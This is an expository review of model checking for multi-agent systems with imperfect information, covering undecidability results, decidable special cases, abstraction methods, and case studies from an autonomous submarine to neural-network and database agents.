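No algorithm can solve the model-checking problem in general when two cooperating agents who see different things face an opponent. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman announced this for ATL, relying on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Many authors repeated the result before Dima and Ţiplea published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

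They show how to turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game for three agents. Agents 1 and 2 can keep a fact called "ok" true forever if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could check ⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩G ok in every model would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can.

The game has finitely many states, but the machine's tape may grow without limit, so the states can't store it. Dima and Ţiplea spread the tape across the game's possible histories, and agent 3's choices keep creating new ones. After a given number of moves, some histories stand for cells and others for the gaps between them. Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the gap to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell that gap from the next cell.

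Suppose the machine is reading some cell and has to move right. In the history for that cell, agent 1 must take the action that matches the machine's move, or "ok" becomes false. Its strategy is uniform, so it takes the same action in the gap. Agent 2 has to copy the move there to keep "ok" true, and it also makes the move in the next cell because it can't distinguish that cell from the gap. The machine is now reading that next cell. The two agents never communicate, but their strategies can keep "ok" true along the whole tape only by simulating the machine correctly. If the machine halts, no available action keeps "ok" true.

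Dima and Ţiplea's proof works for both objective and subjective ability, and it uses only strategies that are easy to compute.

### Making every action public

The construction requires that agents 1 and 2 not see each other's actions. *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem becomes decidable if every agent observes every action. Formally, if an agent cannot distinguish two states and different joint actions take place in them, it must be able to distinguish the resulting states. Checking ATL* with individual, common and distributed knowledge is then 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL* with perfect information.

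The proof relies on the fact that an initial state and a sequence of joint actions determine the whole history. If actions are public, two histories that an agent cannot tell apart must contain the same actions, so they can differ only in their initial states. The agent is therefore uncertain only about which of the finitely many initial states was the actual one.

This makes it possible to build, for each initial state and each subformula, a finite automaton that reads the joint actions so far and accepts if the subformula is now true. For Kᵢφ, the automaton runs the automata for φ for all initial states in parallel. It drops each initial state once agent i could have ruled it out, and accepts if φ is true for all that remain. For ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩, the checker represents a strategy as an infinite tree that branches on the joint actions and lists, at each node, what to do for each initial state. It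 then uses a tree automaton to test whether a suitable strategy exists.

Poker and bridge qualify because the cards are hidden but the moves are not, and many auctions qualify too. Belardinelli and colleagues sketch a three-player version of Battleships in which the players hide their ships at the start, then announce their shots and truthfully report hits. The safe qualifies only if the agent's local state records the last digit entered. Several agents may have keypads, as long as each sees what the others enter.

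Their other example shows how a strategy can satisfy a formula in an unintended way. In the muddy children puzzle, each child sees whether the others have mud on their foreheads but can't see its own. Usually, their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, and the children can then work out the rest from each other's answers. In the model, the father can make either this announcement or the opposite one at each step. The formula says that he has a strategy after which every child eventually knows whether it is muddy. This is true because he can use the two announcements as a code, making the first at step i if child i is muddy and the second if it is not. To rule this out, the formula has to require truthful announcements.

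*Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems Against an Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to a richer logic, strategy logic with knowledge. Its example is rational secret sharing, where self-interested parties each hold a piece of a secret and need a reason to reveal it. *Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the requirement that all actions be public. But these results don't cover systems whose agents keep exchanging private messages, or robots that work out of each other's sight.

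### Ordering agents by what they see

Checking also becomes decidable again if the agents' information forms a hierarchy, so that each agent sees everything that less informed agents see. Actions can then stay private. A vault scenario meets this condition if only one of the two agents sees the code, but not if each sees a different half.

The hierarchy blocks Dima and Ţiplea's construction. If agent 2 sees everything that agent 1 sees, any two histories that agent 2 cannot tell apart also look the same to agent 1. Cells and gaps linked in a chain would then all look the same to agent 1, so it would have to act identically at all of them and could not single out the cell the machine is reading.

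Berthon and colleagues extend this idea to strategy logic by attaching observations to strategies instead of agents. A formula can then describe a robot that loses a sensor halfway through a task. Checking is decidable if strategies introduced deeper inside the formula always use at least as much information as those further out, which is easy to test. The running time is a tower of exponentials whose height depends roughly on how often the formula switches between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves a general theorem that carries decidability results for classes of games over to model checking for ATL\*.

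The condition can accommodate Nash equilibria. The alternative strategies come deeper in the formula, so an agent that sees little has to switch to a strategy that uses more information, but the extra information gives it no advantage. Once the other agents' strategies are fixed, each deviation leads to a single path, and an agent with perfect recall can follow that path by counting steps. The existence of a Nash equilibrium is therefore decidable when the agents' information forms a hierarchy and their strategies involve no randomness.

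Later work connects these questions to computer security, where many policies, like uniformity, are conditions on pairs of runs. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) proves that strategy logic with partial information and a strategy logic for comparing runs can express the same problems, apart from some nested formulas. Model checking is undecidable for both, but a decidable case of one may now yield a decidable case of the other.

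### Bounded recall and other partial methods

For the many systems that have neither public actions nor a hierarchy, one can limit how much agents remember. With a fixed bound n, enlarging each local state to hold the latest n observations reduces the problem to memoryless strategies on a bigger model. Belardinelli and colleagues point out that the problem stays undecidable if memory must be finite but its size is unspecified.

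A bounded-recall strategy is also a perfect-recall strategy that ignores older observations, so if the agents can reach a goal with bounded recall, they can also reach it with perfect recall. But if they can't reach it with bounded recall, they might still reach it with perfect recall. At the two-code safe, for example, remembering two observations is enough for the agent to succeed, but remembering one is not. To conclude that more memory would not help, a checker needs other evidence, such as a strategy for the opponents that blocks the goal whatever the agents do.

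Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2022), developing work from 2018, therefore use three truth values. A result of "true" or "false" under bounded recall also holds under perfect recall, while "undefined" leaves the question open, and the checker can try again with a larger bound. Some questions must stay open at every bound, because if increasing the bound always led to an answer, the full problem would be decidable, which it is not.

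In *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2021) keep perfect recall and look for parts of the model where the relevant agents see everything. Their example is a Mars rover that has to photograph a rock and later drive back from the same spot. The rover needs memory because a memoryless strategy allows only one action at that spot. Their procedure checks claims about ability within the fully visible parts, records the results as new basic facts, and checks the rest of the formula with CTL*, an extension of CTL. If the rest holds on every path, the original formula is true; if it holds on none, the formula is false; otherwise, the procedure gives no answer.

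### Merging states

Abstraction reduces the number of states instead of the agents' memory. *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions* (Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, 2015) merges local states that offer the same actions and agree on the facts in the formula. A fact is true in a merged state if it was true in all the states merged into it, false if false in all of them, and undefined otherwise. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn prove that if a formula is true or false in the merged model, it has the same value in the original one. If the formula is undefined, the checker splits some merged states and tries again.

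If a formula about the 20-bit safe mentions only the door, the checker can merge more than two million states into two, "closed" and "open". These two states are enough to verify that an open safe stays open. Whether the agent can open a closed safe in one step is undefined, because entering a code in the merged closed state may or may not open the door.

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn's example is a version of the bit transmission protocol with a 32-bit message and about 10¹⁹ global states. They work through it by hand and report no running times. A four-state model is enough to show that the sender and the channel may be able to let the receiver learn any given bit, and a two-state model is enough to show that the channel can block the acknowledgement forever.

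Their third formula, which concerns delivery of the whole message, is undefined in the two-state model, and refining that model undoes nearly all the merging. The refined model has only 2³² − 1 fewer states than the original, or about four billion out of 10¹⁹. It is still far larger than the 10¹⁵ or so states that they consider manageable for a model checker, and they note that no smaller abstraction would show whether the formula is true or false. The method's savings thus depend heavily on the property being checked.

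Lomuscio and Michaliszyn also give up uniform strategies to keep checking polynomial in the number of states. As a result, their ability operator describes only what agents may bring about. A 2014 forerunner covered ATL without knowledge, but checking had a higher complexity, Δ₂ᵖ. In 2019, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Vadim Malvone used a similar abstraction for perfect recall, merging states until agents had full information about the merged model, where checking is decidable.

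The 2015 method also cannot prove that an agent doesn't know a true fact. Merging can make an agent confuse states that it could originally tell apart, so the agent may look more ignorant in the merged model than it is. To keep "false" answers reliable, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn count Kᵢφ as false only if φ itself is false in the actual state. At C0, where the code is 0, the agent doesn't know the code, but K code0 is undefined even if the checker merges nothing. Similarly, the method cannot prove that an eavesdropper doesn't know the actual key.

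## What it means to verify an autonomous agent

To get from a model checker's answer to a conclusion about a real vehicle, the group relies on an argument that its papers mostly leave implicit:

1. The model contains every relevant behaviour of the system.
2. The formula states the requirement.
3. The check covers every behaviour of the model.
4. Therefore, the system meets the requirement.

This works for requirements that something happens on every path or that an agent knows something, because extra behaviours in the model can only make them harder to satisfy. But extra behaviours can make it true in the model that an agent doesn't know something, because the agent may be unable to rule out a state that the real system never reaches. They can also make it true that some path exists. For both kinds of claim, the model must contain the relevant behaviours and no others.

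### A submarine modelled as 27 agents

Autosub6000 is an unmanned submarine that surveys the deep sea floor. It has spent 24 hours under Arctic sea ice, out of contact with its ship and beyond rescue if something broke. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*, Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues (2011) used MCMAS to check how the submarine copes with faults.

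They first studied the design with the submarine's engineers and modelled it in Simulink and Stateflow, two standard engineering tools. They then reduced the model to finitely many states, and a compiler translated it into ISPL, the input language of MCMAS. The translated model had 27 agents, including the mission controller, the battery monitor, the forward-looking echosounder, the sea and a human observer on the ship.

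A second compiler injected faults. For each fault, it added an agent that controls when the fault occurs, for example constantly or from a random moment onwards. It also changed the affected subsystem's evolution function so that the subsystem malfunctions at those times. A single model therefore contained both healthy and faulty runs. With thirteen faults, the model had about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ reachable states out of 6.2 × 10²⁷ possible states, and MCMAS checked 85 formulas in just under two hours.

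Ezekiel and colleagues expressed self-diagnosis as knowledge of a fault. The mission controller has a state, mte1, for ending a mission early. Let φ₁ to φ₅ stand for five faults that have occurred or are occurring: low power and four kinds of failure in avoiding obstacles. With K for the mission controller's knowledge, the formula is

AG( mte1 → ( K(φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φ₅) ∧ ¬Kφ₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Kφ₅ ) ).

MCMAS verified that whenever the controller is in mte1, it knows that at least one of the five faults has occurred, but not which.

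The positive half of this result is equivalent to the claim that mte1 only ever occurs after one of the faults. The knowledge operator in K(φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φ₅) adds nothing, because mte1 is part of the controller's own local state and so is true in every state the controller cannot distinguish from the actual one. The operator matters more in the negative half, where it replaces a separate formula for each local state. But that half is a claim about what the controller does not know, so it could be true only because of states that the simplification added.

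Other formulas follow information through the vehicle. One of them is

¬E[ ¬K_echo obstacle U ( K_echo obstacle ∧ ¬AF K_avoid(obstacle ∨ (ice ∧ altitude)) ) ].

It means that whenever the echosounder comes to know of an obstacle, the avoidance system eventually learns of the danger. Danger here means either that there is an obstacle or that the vehicle has reached both its minimum clearance from the ice and its minimum altitude. Similar formulas describe how this knowledge spreads to the avoidance timer and then to each of four subsystems. All of these formulas were true. However, AF sets no deadline, so the first formula would also be true if the avoidance system learned of the obstacle after hitting it.

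The formula for low power shows how easily a formula and a requirement can come apart. Ezekiel and colleagues explain it as saying that the controller enters mte1 when the power is low, provided the vehicle does not look faulty to the human observer:

AG( (¬looks_faulty ∧ low_power) → AF mte1 ).

In their notation, though, the low-power fact is marked so that it becomes true only once the fault has occurred and stopped. Read literally, the formula therefore requires nothing on a run where the power fault never stops. An implication like this is also true if its condition never holds, so a careful engineer would check separately that the condition can hold.

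The checking uncovered bugs in the model, not in the submarine. The researchers corrected them and took this as further assurance that the model was valid. That is only partly convincing, because a modelling error produces a counterexample to investigate only if it makes a formula false, so errors that make formulas true can go unnoticed. The results also cover only the thirteen faults the team thought of.

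### Checking the program's decisions instead

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) avoid most of the modelling. They study systems in which a separate program makes the high-level decisions, using an explicit store of beliefs, goals and plans. They check G B ¬bad ("the program always believes that nothing bad is happening") rather than G ¬bad ("nothing bad ever happens"). This guarantees that the program never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

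They check this by working out which perceptions the program can receive and using a model checker to try every combination of them, however the world may behave. In some cases, they can check the program itself instead of a model of it, which is slower but avoids errors introduced by the modelling.

B differs from the group's K in two ways. B covers only conclusions that the program has drawn and stored in its memory, whereas under K an agent knows everything that follows from its local state. Beliefs, unlike knowledge, can also be false. Suppose a submarine's depth gauge sticks at 100 metres. A program that surfaces whenever it believes it is too deep would pass the check even while the vehicle sank. A model of the whole vehicle could reveal the problem, but only if the model included a stuck gauge.

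Dennis and colleagues argue that a model of the real world contains many assumptions that its users, and even its builders, may not notice. In their approach, engineers add assumptions about the world afterwards, as explicit logical statements. They also point out that the program often replaces a human operator, so a natural question is whether the program makes the decisions the operator would, given the same sensor readings.

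This approach seems right where the control system is well understood and the concern is the agent's decisions. Its narrower conclusion depends on fewer assumptions. It would not have answered the main question about Autosub6000, which was whether information about a fault passes from one subsystem to another. That depends on how the subsystems interact, so it requires either a model of several of them or separate proofs about each that someone then combines. Dennis and colleagues propose combining separate proofs when a system has several agents.

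### Systems with any number of agents

A proof about a system with 27 agents doesn't cover the same system with 28. This hardly matters for a submarine, but the designer of a swarm may not know how many robots will join it. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) began a line of work on verifying systems of every size at once. The designer describes one template agent and one template environment, and S(n) is the system with n copies of the agent.

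The aim is to find a cutoff, a number c such that a formula is true in S(c) exactly when it is true in every S(n) with n ≥ c. Checking the systems up to size c then shows whether the formula holds in all larger ones. The first method required agents to move in lockstep. *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, removed this restriction, using trains as its example.

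Each train runs on its own circular track, and all the tracks pass through one narrow tunnel. A train is waiting, in the tunnel or away. A controller's light is green at first, turns red when a train enters and turns green again when it leaves. Trains can enter only on green. The requirement is that a train in the tunnel knows that no other train is in there:

AG(tunnelᵢ → Kᵢ ¬tunnelⱼ), for every two different trains i and j.

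The two-train system has eight reachable states. Train 1 is in the tunnel in two of them, and in both the light is red and train 2 is waiting or away. So when train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not, and vice versa. Adding more trains doesn't change this, because whenever one train is in the tunnel, the light is red and all the others are outside. Checking this formula on the two-train system is therefore enough to verify it for every larger system.

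Other systems have no cutoff. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's counterexample, every agent can either retire for good or do a lap and come back, but each lap requires one more agent to have retired first. With c agents, there can be at most c − 1 laps, so the statement "if one agent does c − 1 laps, no other agent ever does one" is true. With c + 1 agents it is false, because the first agent can retire after its laps and let another do one. Such a formula exists for every c, so no number of agents can serve as a cutoff.

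The method applies if the environment can match every sequence of shared actions that a single agent might take. The train controller can do this because a train alternates between entering and leaving, and the controller is back at green before it deals with another train. In the counterexample, an agent might start with a lap, but the environment has to start with a retirement, so it cannot match that agent. No method can work for all systems, because the general problem is undecidable.

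The formulas also may not use X, which would make it possible to count the agents, and they may apply negation only to basic facts. The second restriction rules out ¬K, so the method, like the three-valued abstraction, can prove that an agent knows something but not that it doesn't. For example, a waiting train in the model doesn't know whether the tunnel is free, but the method cannot prove this for every number of trains. It also could not handle the formula about mte1.

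*Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) gives cutoff procedures for three classes of system, which differ in how agents interact with each other and the environment. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) also allows variables that can take infinitely many values.

### Agents that contain neural networks

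In the systems described so far, a person writes each agent's protocol and evolution function. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network for the agent's perception. The agent's local state has a private part and a percept, which the network computes from the state of the environment. A hand-written protocol still lists the actions the agent may take.

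The networks consist of nodes that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A checker can therefore describe a network by linear inequalities, with a 0-or-1 variable for each node showing which case applies. A standard solver then searches for a violation of the formula. Each additional time step adds more copies of the networks, so the problem grows fast.

The test case was VerticalCAS, a prototype system that warns pilots of collisions and advises them every second on how to climb or descend. It uses nine neural networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 nodes. The researchers put it in two aircraft and checked, among other things, whether one pilot can ensure that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds. From two of four starting positions, the fastest method checked five seconds of flight in under ten seconds of computation. From the other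 two, checking three seconds of flight took between one and 17 minutes, and no method finished checking four seconds within an hour.

These results cover a narrow range of cases. Each check allowed the starting altitude to vary by only two feet either way. The aircraft also started 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, so even the longest check ended 20 seconds before a collision could occur. The strategies are also not uniform, because they may depend on the other aircraft's altitude, while the pilot's local state contains only the aircraft's own climb rate and the last advisory. As in the group's early work on ATL, a "true" result therefore means that the pilot may bring about the outcome, perhaps by luck.

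*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that consist of a neural network without memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) allows the network to have memory, which it updates at every step, and lets several such agents act together. These agents no longer have a written protocol. The 2025 paper's specifications are in linear temporal logic (LTL). A formula in LTL describes a single path and must be true on every path. The basic facts in these formulas are inequalities about the environment, such as a limit on an angle.

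They use two methods to work out where a system can get to. The fast one keeps only a lower and an upper bound for every quantity. In their example, a small network has inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and its memory z starts at 0. At each step, with ReLU(v) standing for the larger of v and 0, it computes

z_new = ReLU( ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z_old ).

The first inner term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. The fast method uses only these bounds, which would allow z to grow by 1 at every step, so it cannot confirm that z is at most 2 after three steps. But z always stays at 0, because both terms use the same inputs and the second is never smaller than the first. The slower, exact method tracks such connections. The checker tries the fast method first, then uses its bounds to simplify the exact problem.

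Some requirements have no time limit. To prove that a property is always true, the checker looks for a set of states that includes every initial state, that the system cannot leave, and in which the property always holds. To refute a claim that an event eventually happens, it looks for a path that returns to an earlier state without the event occurring, since the system could repeat that loop forever. Neither search always succeeds, and Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification without time limits is undecidable.

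| | Akintunde and colleagues (2020) | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the network | perception only | the whole policy, with memory |
| Formulas | what a group can bring about within k steps | what happens on every path |
| Knowledge operators | none | none |
| Unlimited time | excluded | allowed, but the answer may be "unknown" |
| Largest networks tested | nine per aircraft, with seven layers of 45 nodes | two recurrent layers of 32 nodes |
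| Longest completed checks | five steps | unlimited in some cases, otherwise 10 to 20 steps |

In the best result of 2025, the checker proved within 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 nodes keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. Checking a simulated moon lander's angle after ten steps took seven to nine minutes, about a quarter of the time that the group's 2023 method needed. The paper's claim of a tenfold speed-up holds mainly for the early steps, some of which the fast method settles on its own. With several agents, the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

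The proof about the pole depends on the same premises as the submarine's. The cart's equations contain trigonometric functions, which the researchers replaced with linear pieces. The small errors this introduces can add up over an unlimited run, so the result applies to the original equations only if the accumulated error is bounded. The formula, as printed, limits the pole's angle to at most ε but sets no lower limit, so a pole that falls the other way satisfies it. This may be just a slip in the write-up, but a checker would prove such a formula without flagging the missing limit.

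*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) combines the two lines of work by studying systems in which any number of agents use neural networks for perception.

### Agents that work on databases

Software agents that process orders or invoices raise another problem of coverage, because a database can hold infinitely many different values. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013), in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, model such agents with databases as their local states. Their logic adds quantifiers to CTLK. One could use it to require, for example, that every customer who has paid eventually knows that the order has shipped:

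AG ∀x ( Paid(x) → AF K_customer Shipped(x) ).

The variable x refers to the same order at both moments, even if thousands of others arrive in between.

Model checking is undecidable for these systems in general, but Belardinelli and colleagues found conditions under which a finite model is enough. One pair of conditions works for every formula of the logic. The number of different values in the system at any moment must stay below a fixed limit, and the system's behaviour must depend only on how values are related. For example, an order for "Smith" must lead to the same possibilities as an order for "Jones", apart from the name. The checker can then reuse names that have left the database, so a finite stock of names can stand for infinitely many. Model checking is then EXPSPACE-complete, so it may need memory exponential in the size of the input.

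The group has recently returned to agents and data with *Formal Verification of Agentic Systems over Operational Data*, an August 2026 paper by Alejandro Mercado and Lomuscio that SAIL lists.

If a large language model makes an agent's decisions, the condition about names is hard to guarantee, because the name is part of the model's input and changing it may change the decision. Language models also usually choose their output partly at random. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that standard temporal logics assume that a system either satisfies a property or does not, whereas the safety of such an agent is probabilistic. It describes a probabilistic version of CTL, in which a formula can require that a property hold with probability at least p.

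Another option is to verify the ordinary program around the language model, using a formal model in which the language model can return any output. One of the survey's example formulas, G(¬auth → ¬access), forbids access to data while the agent is not authenticated. If the surrounding program checks authentication before every query, the formula is true whatever the language model does. Like the method of Dennis and colleagues, this requires no assumptions about external input. But it can establish only what the surrounding program enforces, and not, for instance, that the agent pays the right invoice.
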